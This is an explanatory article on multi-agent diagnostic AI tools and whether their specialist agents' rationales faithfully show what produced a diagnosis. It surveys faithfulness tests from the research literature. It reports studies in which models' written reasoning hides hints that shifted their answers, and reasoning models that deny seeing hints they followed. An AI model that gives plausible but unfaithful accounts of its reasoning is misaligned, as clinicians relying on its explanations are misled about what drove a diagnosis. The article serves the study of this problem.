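# Do specialist agents' rationales make multi-agent diagnostic AI transparent?

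## How does a multi-agent diagnostic tool work, and what explanation does it give?

A multi-agent diagnostic tool is software that gives a patient's case to several AI "specialists" and returns one diagnosis. Each specialist is a language model instructed to assess the case as, say, a cardiologist or neurologist would. It writes a diagnosis and the reasons for it. In some tools, the specialists then exchange comments. A final program reads what they wrote and produces a diagnosis and a summary for the clinician. Research groups began publishing such tools around 2024 and have tested them mostly on written cases. Such a tool produces far more explanatory text than one that returns only the name of a disease. Whether that text shows what produced the diagnosis is a separate question from whether the diagnosis is right.

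### The parts and their names

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a text, and it writes by adding one small piece at a time. The text it starts from, called the prompt, contains instructions, the patient's details, and anything else the designers include. Developers train the model beforehand on enormous amounts of writing, but its only information about this patient is in the prompt.

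An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and a place in a workflow. The term implies nothing about ability, so a "cardiology agent" need not have had any more training in cardiology than the "neurology agent" in the same system. Often the two are the same model with different prompts. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a system as agentic if it had at least one of four features: intermediate outputs that shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, a memory that lasts across steps, or several roles with delegated tasks. Asking a general-purpose model a medical question and reading its answer did not qualify.

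A specialist agent is prompted to assess the case as a specialist in a given medical field would. The synthesiser is the agent that reads the specialists' opinions and writes the final diagnosis and summary (papers also use other names, such as "selector").

The agents produce overlapping kinds of text. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A rationale is the written reasons an agent gives for its answer, and it may come before or after. The transcript is the full log of what the agents wrote to one another. A model's earlier words feed into its later ones, so written reasoning can influence an agent's answer only if it comes before the answer, though reasons written afterward can still influence the next agent that reads them.

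### One patient, five stages

Two early designs set the pattern for later tools. MedAgents, by Tang and colleagues (2024), recruits expert agents for the question, collects their analyses and condenses them into a report. The agents revise the report until they agree, and the system derives its decision from the agreed version. MDAgents, by Kim and colleagues (2024), adds a first step that rates how complex the case is, then sends easy cases to a single agent and harder ones to a team.

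In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department with two days of breathlessness and a sharp pain in the right side of her chest that worsens when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91%, and she has no fever. Her chest X-ray is clear, and her heart tracing shows a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. Her troponin, a protein that leaks from strained or damaged heart muscle, is slightly high. A blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) would account for all of this, but doctors would also have to consider a heart attack.

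| Stage | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialists | The case, with an instruction to name the relevant specialties | Cardiology, respiratory medicine, haematology |
| Independent opinions | The case and a role prompt, separately for each agent | Cardiology: heart attack, 60%, citing pain and troponin. Respiratory medicine: embolism, 80%, citing low oxygen with a clear X-ray. Haematology: embolism, 85%, citing the recent surgery |
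| Discussion | The case, the agent's own opinion and the other two | Cardiology switches to embolism and adds that a clot can strain the heart and raise troponin. The others keep their answers |
| Synthesis | The case and the opinions, from the last round or from every round | Embolism, 90%; heart attack as the alternative |
| Final report | The synthesiser's answer, sometimes with the opinions | A paragraph that recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries and notes that all three specialists agree |

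Only text passes between the stages. The cardiology agent does not retain its first opinion, so when the discussion begins, the software pastes that opinion and the other two agents' opinions into a new prompt. The transcript is therefore a complete record of the text the agents exchanged, which is a large part of why people call such systems transparent. However, it does not record the computation that turned each prompt into an opinion.

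The final report is also newly written. In the example, it includes the agents' agreement but omits the cardiology agent's initial diagnosis of a heart attack. A clinician would have to open the transcript to learn about that diagnosis.

### MeDxAgent

Real systems skip or merge some of these stages. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a fixed panel and no discussion. MedAgents and MDAgents receive the whole case at the start, whereas a doctor has to find things out by asking, so MeDxAgent includes a questioning agent. This agent asks a simulated patient one question per turn, for up to 20 turns. The patient is another language model, which answers from a written case and replies "I don't know" if the case doesn't contain the answer. As the dialogue proceeds, a summarising agent rewrites it as a case note.

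From the tenth turn, ten physician agents read that note. Nine are specialists (cardiology, pulmonology, gastroenterology, neurology, endocrinology, nephrology, rheumatology, haematology and dermatology) and one is a general physician. Each agent returns three diagnoses, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a short reason for each, so the synthesiser receives 30 candidates.

The agents get little specialist instruction. The cardiology prompt has general rules about format and confidence, plus a few lines telling the agent to consider conditions such as ischaemia, heart failure and arrhythmia, use the heart tracing and blood markers, and separate cardiac from pulmonary causes. All ten agents read the same note and run on the same model (GPT-4o in the main experiments), with the randomness setting at zero. Any differences between their answers must therefore come almost entirely from the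 few specialist lines in each prompt.

The synthesiser acts as a senior attending physician and is instructed not to decide by majority vote: "A diagnosis from the single relevant specialist outweighs five irrelevant ones." It must also treat the general physician's opinion as an unbiased baseline. For the woman with the knee replacement, one respiratory opinion could therefore outweigh those of five agents from specialties such as dermatology and nephrology. The rule is sensible, but the weights aren't calculated. The synthesiser judges relevance from the note, and its output format has fields for a disease, a score and a reason, but not for the weight each specialist received. A second selecting agent then merges the three surviving diagnoses with three from a knowledge graph (a database that links symptoms to diseases) and writes its own reasons, so a specialist's rationale has been rewritten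 twice by other agents before the tool gives a diagnosis.

A case whose full dialogue Sanghvi and colleagues print shows that the final explanation can omit both the specialists' role and a change in ranking. The patient is a 59-year-old man with jaundice, a high level of the antibody IgG4 and a mass where the bile ducts leave the liver. At turn 15, the specialist panel's combined list ranked an IgG4-related bile duct disease first, autoimmune pancreatitis second and an inflammatory mass in the liver third. The accompanying reasons included the specialties behind the first two. The knowledge graph gave the same order. The final selecting agent then swapped second and third place. Its reasons included laboratory and biopsy findings, but no mention of any specialist or the swap. The benchmark's correct answers were the two lower-ranked diagnoses, both of which the simulated patient had named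 among his past illnesses at turn 6.

Each entry in an agent's output gives the disease, then the score, then the reason, and GPT-4o has no separate thinking step before it answers. The agent therefore generates the reason for its first-choice diagnosis after it has named and scored the disease. The reason may still correctly describe what led to that diagnosis and score, but writing it did not influence them.

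MeDxAgent diagnosed 57.4% of 4,421 cases correctly, compared with 47.1% for a plain version with one questioning agent and one diagnosing agent. The specialist panel accounts for a modest part of that gain. Removing it from the full system lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. But adding it alone to an intermediate version also lowered accuracy, from 52.8% to 51.1%, because repeated predictions across the specialists raised the confidence score and ended consultations too early. The panel is therefore useful in combination with the other components, but these averages don't show whether any particular specialist's reasons decided any particular diagnosis.

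### MAI-DxO

Another Microsoft group produced the most publicised results. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) and tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a two- or three-sentence abstract and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper" model that holds the case file.

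Its panel has five members, each named for a job rather than a medical specialty. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests of little value, and Dr. Checklist does silent quality control. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

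One model plays every member of the panel. Nori and colleagues write that "a single language model role-plays five distinct medical personas". 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the later version, also describes five virtual doctors played by the same underlying model.

That later version appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, together with a company announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system diagnosed 83% of the 304 hard cases correctly. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians scored 36% when they could use textbooks and web searches and 22% when they could not. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. 박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, while in a hospital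 such cases would go to specialists or a team. The whole comparison was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish patient outcomes.

These numbers don't isolate what the panel adds, but the 2025 paper also compares OpenAI's o3 model with and without it. With a minimal prompt and no panel, o3 reached 78.6% accuracy. Inside MAI-DxO, with no limit on spending, it reached 81.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, though the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Most other models gained significantly in accuracy, and the weaker ones gained the most. For a strong model, then, the panel seems to have reduced costs more than it improved accuracy, and most of the system's lead over the physicians was already present without the panel.

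Nori and colleagues also read through cases in which the panel and plain o3 disagreed, and they credit particular roles for the difference. In one, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 pursued antibiotic toxicity, ordered brain imaging and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's run, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital in the first round, the panel asked the patient about sanitiser, and the total cost was $795. Crediting particular roles is a natural reading of the transcript, but the five configurations they compare don't test it, because all have the same panel members and differ in whether the panel may ask questions, order tests, track a budget or run several times in parallel. Sanghvi and colleagues criticise MAI-DxO, MedAgents and MDAgents because their builders report the gain of the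 whole system without isolating what each agent contributed.

### Same model and same input, or different ones

MeDxAgent has ten physician agents and MAI-DxO has five, but in each system a single model plays all of them, and they all work from the same facts. A message from one agent can point to a finding or draw an inference from it, but it cannot give another agent a new fact about the patient. MeDxAgent also instructs its synthesiser to use the consultation as primary evidence and the specialists' opinions as a supplement. The synthesiser could reach the diagnosis without the specialists and still cite them in its summary.

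When agents hold different information, it is easier to tell where a claim came from. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) divides the case file among four agents. The patient agent has the history and symptoms, a measurement agent has the examination findings, a moderator has the correct diagnosis, and the doctor agent has only an objective and must get the rest by asking. If the doctor agent cites a blood pressure reading, the reading must have come through a message, unless the model made it up. AgentClinic is a test environment with a single doctor, not a panel of advisers, but the same division could work in a panel. If only a radiology agent could see the invented patient's scan, a synthesiser that correctly described the clot's position would almost certainly have got it from the radiology agent's opinion.

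The agents can also run on different models. Schmidgall and colleagues paired a GPT-4 doctor with patients run on various models, and the doctor's accuracy fell from 52% with a GPT-4 patient to 46% with one run on Mixtral, an open model. Some designers combine models trained for separate specialties. Different models can bring different knowledge to the same case note, which changing the job title in a prompt does not do. The term "multi-agent" covers all of these arrangements, so the number of specialists is hard to interpret without knowing which one a tool uses.

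### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Accuracy concerns the diagnosis alone. If the CT scan shows a clot in the woman's lung, the tool was accurate, whatever reasons it printed.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. In the jaundice case, the first-ranked diagnosis was not one of the correct answers, but the reason given for it at turn 15 was plausible. It cited raised IgG4, liver tests that fit the diagnosis, and a biopsy with the expected kind of cells. Those findings were real, and many readers would have accepted the conclusion.

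Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives this definition, separates faithfulness from plausibility, and warns that people who rate explanations by how good they look are measuring plausibility. Suppose a triage nurse had typed "query PE", for pulmonary embolism, at the top of the woman's record, and this note tipped every agent's answer. The final report cites the surgery, the low oxygen and the clear X-ray, but not the nurse's note. Its diagnosis is accurate and its explanation is plausible, even medically sound, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the note that tipped the agents' answers.

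Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so practically all explanations would fail a strict standard, and it would give no help in choosing among them. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. If the low oxygen influenced the agents' answers along with the nurse's line, the report on the woman's case is partly faithful. It is then more useful to her doctor than a report in which none of the cited findings mattered, but less useful than one that mentioned the nurse's line.

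## Why might separate specialist rationales make a diagnosis transparent?

Builders of multi-agent diagnostic tools often present the transcript as an answer to the "black box" problem, in which a neural network returns a diagnosis without showing how it got there. Much of their case is that clinicians can read what the agents wrote. A better argument, which doesn't depend on believing the agents, is that when a system works by passing text between separate parts, an investigator can examine those parts separately.

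### The argument from readable messages

In *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)*, Assadi Shalmani, Khani and colleagues (2026) make a particularly strong claim that separate rationales make a diagnosis transparent. Their system copies a hospital's referral chain. A primary care agent reads the patient's record and refers the case to one of ten specialty agents, which normally passes it to one of 30 subspecialty agents. An agent that refers a case must name the recipient and give a clinical reason. They write that "every referral and justification appear explicitly in the dialogue", so a clinician can see which agent raised a concern and which alternatives the agents ruled out. They also built a version in which a supervising agent relayed the messages, and report that the relay lost 8% of the information on average.

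Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* that a single model can be very hard to understand, whereas agents write to each other in ordinary language, which makes the reasoning "more transparent and interpretable". Later in the review, they warn that the complexity of multi-agent systems may make them harder to interpret than a single agent.

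In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement between the models as part of the explanation for a psychiatric diagnosis. Three different models, each with extra training on mental-health conversations, read the same exchange between psychiatrist and patient and independently name a disorder. A reasoning agent compares their answers and writes the final diagnosis with "an auditable rationale traceable to the output of the contributing model". The software keeps all three answers, so a clinician can see when the models disagree.

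The claim has also appeared in *Nature*, where *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) introduced DeepRare, a system that links language-model agents to more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources. Ten rare-disease specialists reviewed 180 of its cases and scored the accuracy of its references at 95.4%. As *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains, this score measures only reference accuracy. It is good evidence that the citations are sound, but it does not establish whether the cited sources led the system to its diagnosis.

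In *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, the Oxford researcher Hazem Zohny compares such systems with doctors. He distinguishes mechanistic transparency, or insight into a system's inner workings, from "reasoning transparency", the ability to state in ordinary language the steps and considerations behind an output. His example is Google's AMIE, in which one agent talks to the patient and another works out the care plan. AMIE writes out its analysis and cites guidelines by number, so a doctor can look them up. Human doctors rely heavily on tacit expertise and mental shortcuts that they can't fully explain, and are trusted anyway. Zohny argues that AMIE lays out its reasoning more systematically than most doctors do. In a blinded comparison with simulated patients, its treatment recommendations matched guidelines 89% to 93% of the time, against 75% to 81% for primary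 care physicians.

Zohny concedes that some of AMIE's written deliberation may be after-the-fact justification, and suggests that its guideline citations may deserve more weight than its apparent thinking aloud. That seems right, but a guideline citation lets a doctor check whether a recommendation is defensible, not how the system reached it. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), a paper on AMIE, points out that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so agreement with guidelines is also an imperfect sign of good reasoning. And if doctors' accounts of their own thinking are partly reconstructed too, comparing them with AMIE's shows that AMIE writes more down, not that more of what it writes is true.

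### What a text-only log makes possible

Because the transcript is a complete record of what the agents exchanged, anyone with a search function can check whether a finding in the final summary came from the case or from a message. (The argument lapses for systems whose agents exchange hidden states, the models' internal numbers, instead of text.)

A single model's chain of thought isn't divided the way separate specialists' rationales are. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital essay, argues that medical AI shows its reasoning largely because hard problems force it to write out intermediate steps, and calls this transparency fragile. Dividing the case file among agents, as AgentClinic does, can build the need to write out those steps into the system. Early experiments offer some support for dividing the work. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated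 Reasoning* (2023) reports that when a model answered subquestions in separate contexts, its reasoning was more faithful than ordinary chain of thought on tests that used biased prompts. However, those contexts held separate pieces of a problem, whereas most specialist agents read the whole case.

Separate steps also give an investigator specific places to look for an error. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared ways of explaining failures in agents that handled airline bookings and web research. Checking the execution log against a list of rules reliably identified what had gone wrong in a particular run. Scores for the importance of each feature, a standard way to explain a single prediction, didn't do this reliably, though they showed what tended to accompany failure across many runs. The researchers still call written reasoning "necessary but insufficient",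 because agents report it themselves, and recommend comparing each stated intention with the action that followed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would turn the system's failure into success. If there are several, the earliest is used. To find these errors, three experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each labelling 184 failures on general tasks, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

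Language models can now do part of this job. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark. The strongest models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long logs, which average 29. They named the right agent in 57% to 82% of logs. The breathless woman's case, with three specialists and one round of discussion, would produce a short log. But every log in the benchmark comes from a run that had already failed, and a clinician reading a new diagnosis doesn't know whether it contains an error.

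An investigator can also remove one agent and run the case again. In one example from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the final agent answered a question correctly with five agents' outputs in its prompt. When one agent was removed, it chose a wrong option, even though two of the remaining agents had independently picked the correct answer.

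The structural argument holds for investigators who have time and access to the software, but clinicians are in a different position. *Within the MDT Room* (2026), which proposes a visual workspace for agent debates, observes that long text logs may be complete and still be of little help to a clinician who needs to inspect or correct the reasoning in time.

### What the log leaves open

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Call the patient's case *x* and the role prompt of specialist number *i* *rᵢ*. Each specialist is a function *f* that turns these into a rationale *eᵢ* and an answer *aᵢ*, which together form its message *mᵢ*. The synthesiser is a function *g* that turns the case and the messages into a diagnosis *d* and a summary *s*:

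*f*(*x*, *rᵢ*) = (*eᵢ*, *aᵢ*) = *mᵢ*

*g*(*x*, *m₁*, …, *mₙ*) = (*d*, *s*)

If the agents discuss the case, *f* also takes the other agents' earlier messages as input. A full log contains everything in these two lines except *f* and *g* themselves.

That matters because *f* has two outputs, and the notation doesn't require one to describe how the other was produced. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a single model's decision as depending on the prompt and on unseen influences such as habits from training, and its explanation as depending on the prompt, the decision and separate unseen influences. An explanation can therefore fit a decision perfectly and leave out what produced it. The synthesiser also takes *x* as an input, so it may not need anything from the specialists.

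Three separate questions follow.

| Question | What an answer has to compare |
|---|---|
| Own-answer faithfulness | The reasons in *eᵢ* with whatever produced *aᵢ* |
| Message influence | The actual *d* with the diagnosis *g* would return if *mᵢ* were different or missing and *x* stayed the same (or, in a discussion, another agent's answer with and without *mᵢ*) |
| Report fidelity | The summary *s* with the messages, including any dissent, and with what settled *d* |

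Suppose that, for the woman with the knee replacement, the triage nurse's "query PE" sways only the respiratory agent. The agent's rationale cites low oxygen and a clear X-ray, but these did not produce its answer. Without the respiratory opinion, the synthesiser would have returned a heart attack. The summary correctly reports that this opinion settled the diagnosis and that cardiology dissented. Message influence and report fidelity are both fine here, but the clinician gets a correct account of a deliberation that depended on an unfaithful rationale.

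In a version of this example without the nurse's note, each specialist's stated reasons are its real ones. The respiratory agent, for instance, would have changed its answer if the X-ray had shown pneumonia. But the synthesiser would diagnose embolism from the case alone, whatever the specialists wrote. Its summary lists their opinions correctly and attributes the diagnosis to the case findings. The transcript therefore contains faithful explanations of three opinions that did not affect the diagnosis.

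Report fidelity can also fail on its own. Suppose the specialists' rationales are faithful, and the haematology agent's point about recent surgery changes the synthesiser's diagnosis from heart attack to embolism. But the summary attributes the change to the low oxygen and says that all three specialists agreed from the start. A doctor who read the transcript would see from cardiology's original answer that they had not all agreed, but she could not tell that the surgery had changed the diagnosis.

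In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of much simpler agents to play small games with a message channel. In some cases, an agent's messages predicted its own next move but had no effect on the other agent. The researchers called the first property "positive signaling" and an effect on the other agent "positive listening", and noted that most existing measures captured only signaling.

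*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested how a rationale affects a language model that reads it, by changing only the rationale given to a verifying agent and keeping the evidence and proposed answer the same. Across 400 general-knowledge questions, passing on the original rationale instead of none changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most one percentage point. Planting a factual error in the rationale changed the final answer in 2% to 30% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of error. It more often changed the verifier's judgement of whether the answer was supported, in 34% to 55% of cases when the prompt asked for a check of the rationale and in 10% to 22% when it didn't. A rationale can therefore have little effect on the answer but a large effect on how well supported it appears. None of these figures depends on whether the rationale reflected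 how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

The same questions expose gaps in the systems whose builders make the strongest claims. In CPS-Net, separate prediction programs, trained on sequences of medical codes from patients' records, rank the possible next diagnoses. The agents read the ranking and keep the top code by default. They departed from the programs' choices in 1,011 of 3,000 test cases, which raised the share of correct first choices from 44.2% to 48.8%, so the agents do affect the outcome. In the other two thirds of cases, the diagnosis is the one the programs ranked first. The programs give probabilities without reasons, so an agent's clinical reasons can't explain why that code ranked first, though they may explain why the agent kept it.

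Even when an agent visibly departs from the program's ranking, its reason can be hard to determine. In the case that Assadi Shalmani and colleagues print, a 67-year-old woman on dialysis had already had a heart attack. The program ranked "old heart attack" first, at 38.7%, and coronary disease without angina second, at 34.6%. The agent chose the second, which was correct. Its instructions allow it to reorder codes within a subspecialty only when the lower-ranked code is the exact variant used in the record. According to the paper's summary, the agent explained that the disease was probably progressing silently because nerve damage hid the symptoms. That explanation is medically reasonable, but it isn't the permitted reason for the switch, and we can't tell from the dialogue which of the two reasons led to the agent's choice.

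The psychiatric system's three diagnosing models must return only the name and code of a disorder, so there are no rationales to trace. In one example, a patient has flashbacks after an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. Two models answered post-traumatic stress disorder, and the third answered "Unknown". The reasoning agent then wrote that the third model might be "more cautious" or might need more symptoms. The final diagnosis was correct and a clinician can trace the vote, but the explanation for the third model's answer is a guess.

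### Scoring transparency in intensive care

Chen, Albarqawi and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making*, scored the transparency of a single-agent and a multi-agent system. They asked each system to predict death and length of stay, which are forecasts and not diagnoses, from the records of 150 intensive-care patients. In the multi-agent system, separate agents read the laboratory results, the vital signs and the notes, an integration agent combined their findings, and another agent made the predictions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Averaged over eight runs, the multi-agent system predicted deaths slightly better (59% correct against 56%) and had a smaller error on length of stay (4.37 days against 5.82), but it scored slightly lower on transparency (85.5% against 86.21%).

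The score comes from an agent that reads the explanation. It rates explainability by whether the text identifies important factors and gives clear reasons. It rates interpretability by how well a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text considers alternative scenarios, and traceability by the documentation of data sources and decision steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the multi-agent design keeps nearly the same transparency despite its added complexity. However, a gap of 0.71 points is too small to favour either design, and the score measures something closer to plausibility and good record-keeping than to faithfulness.

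The evidence for CPS-Net's transparency has the same limitation. A separate language model compared 100 pairs of transcripts and rated CPS-Net's above the supervised version's for justification (71%), clinical reasoning (84%) and explanation of the predictions (93%). Assadi Shalmani and colleagues say practising physicians still need to evaluate CPS-Net.

Chen and colleagues' transparency agent would give a high score to an explanation that included a high creatinine level, the reason failing kidneys raise the risk of death, and a citation to the laboratory table. The score would be just as high if the creatinine had played no part in the prediction. To find out whether it had, they would have had to change the creatinine value, run the system again and see whether the predicted risk changed.

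## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested?

Changing the creatinine value and rerunning the system is an example of a general method. Nobody can read a language model's reasons directly from its internal numbers, so researchers change something the model works from, rerun it, count how often the output changes, and compare the result with what the explanation implied. Most current tests derive from two 2023 papers, one that altered the reasoning a model had written and another that planted misleading hints in the prompt.

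Comparing an explanation with an expert's is quicker than testing its faithfulness, but it measures plausibility instead. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately for medical explanations. In one example, about kidney transplants from elderly donors, a model's explanation scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. The paper also shows that unrelated texts can get a high similarity score. A standard measure gave a score of 0.88 when comparing an expert's note on pain relief for broken ribs with a garbled passage about a software lesson.

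### Changing the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's answer depends on the chain of thought that precedes it. They gave a large model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most three to six sentences long.

In their truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they put the shortened text back into the prompt and ask the model for the answer again. They count how often this answer matches the one given with the full reasoning. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably did little to produce it. They may be post-hoc rationalisation, meaning reasons that support an answer the model had already reached.

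The results depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, which the model could mostly answer without any reasoning.

In a stricter version of the test, called corruption, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct reasoning multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer to that question therefore depended on the written steps.

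Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the text helped only by giving the model more computing time. Accuracy was no better than with no reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information. These findings are for a 2023 model and may not hold for current ones.

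The usual summary of such tests is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Let *x* be the case, *c* a chain of *n* steps, *c*₋ⱼ the same chain without step *j*, and *a*(*x*, *c*) the answer the model gives after reading both:

share of causal steps = (number of steps *j* for which *a*(*x*, *c*₋ⱼ) ≠ *a*(*x*, *c*)) ÷ *n*

Suppose the respiratory agent in the breathless woman's case writes four sentences: "Her oxygen is low. Her X-ray is clear, so pneumonia is unlikely. She had surgery three weeks ago. This is probably an embolism." If the answer changes only when the tester removes the sentence about the X-ray, the share of sentences that affect the answer is 25%.

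The fourth sentence can mislead a tester, because a model that reads "this is probably an embolism" can copy the diagnosis. Lanham and colleagues avoided this in their paraphrasing test by rewording only the beginning of each chain of reasoning and letting the model write the rest. Agents in tools such as MeDxAgent give their reason after the answer, so removing steps can't change the answer, and a tester has to change the case instead.

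Neither result of a truncation test is conclusive, because reasons written after the fact can be accurate and reasoning that influences the answer can omit something important. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they treated each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) more often than those of a model with 175 billion. A model that can already answer correctly without written steps has little need of them, so this difference doesn't establish that smaller models give more faithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examined the measure on other model families in light of this connection to accuracy.

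Newer work shows that models act on their reasoning when it contains something new. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning to discourage it from listing a particular item in its answer. They ran each query 100 times with the insertion and 100 times without. Strongly worded insertions made the item appear less often, with median drops of 83 to 94 percentage points across three models. This is good evidence that reasoning text sometimes has a causal effect on the answer.

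### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, changed the prompt rather than the reasoning. They added features that favoured a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their reasoning gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern.

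The nurse's "query PE" would work as a hint of this kind. A tester proceeds in four steps:

1. Run each case without the hint and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, and run the case again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those rationales admit that the hint played a part.

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose rationale admits the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hint)

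Suppose a tester adds hints to 200 cases, 60 answers switch, and 15 of those 60 rationales mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 140 cases are excluded because a rationale may be correct without mentioning a hint that had no effect. The tester should also report the switching rate, here 30%, because a model that follows 2% of hints and mentions none misleads fewer readers than one that follows 80% and mentions half. Some answers would switch by chance, so the tester should also run the unhinted cases more than once.

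The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. Many current models write a long passage of "thinking" before a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced and found a reference to the hint in 88% of the thinking passages but only 33% of the visible answers. A diagnostic tool that passes on only the visible answer would therefore leave out most of these references. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers have also documented reasoning models that deny seeing any hint while following it.

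Deciding whether a rationale acknowledges a hint is difficult. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models with several kinds of hint, including a line attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. At least 80% of the switched answers came with no acknowledgement. They used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement could still be high because most rationales contained no acknowledgement.

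Zaman and Srivastava's larger objection is that an omission may show only that an explanation is incomplete, not that it is unfaithful. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one model. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it barely rose for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

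They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Let *x*ₕ be the case with the hint, *c*ₕ the reasoning the model writes when it sees the hint, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the indirect effect, the tester takes the reasoning that the model wrote when the prompt included the nurse's note and pastes it into a prompt without the note. If this still raises the probability that the model gives to embolism, the note influenced the answer through the reasoning. With the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

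So the hint test can't show that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava describe it as a test of whether a model reports a known influence, which seems right. That reporting still matters a great deal to a clinician. If a nurse's note biases the model's reasoning towards embolism and the model doesn't mention the note, the reasoning may still affect the diagnosis, but the doctor wouldn't know that the tool was repeating the nurse's guess. The test's more serious weakness is that it can only detect influences that somebody thought to plant.

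### Editing the case

A tester can also take a finding that the rationale cites, delete it from the case and run the model again. This is a form of ablation, meaning the removal of one part of a system or its input to see what changes. It works whether the rationale comes before or after the answer. There are four possible results:

| | Rationale cites the finding | Rationale omits the finding |
|---|---|---|
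| **Answer changes** | The citation fits the evidence | The finding had an influence that the rationale hides |
| **Answer stays the same** | The finding may have played no part, or something else made up for its absence | The omission fits the evidence |

A counterfactual edit replaces a fact instead of deleting it. The tester might change the woman's clear X-ray to one that shows pneumonia, then check the new diagnosis and rationale. If the agent still diagnoses embolism and cites "low oxygen with a clear X-ray", its rationale is wrong, because the X-ray is no longer clear.

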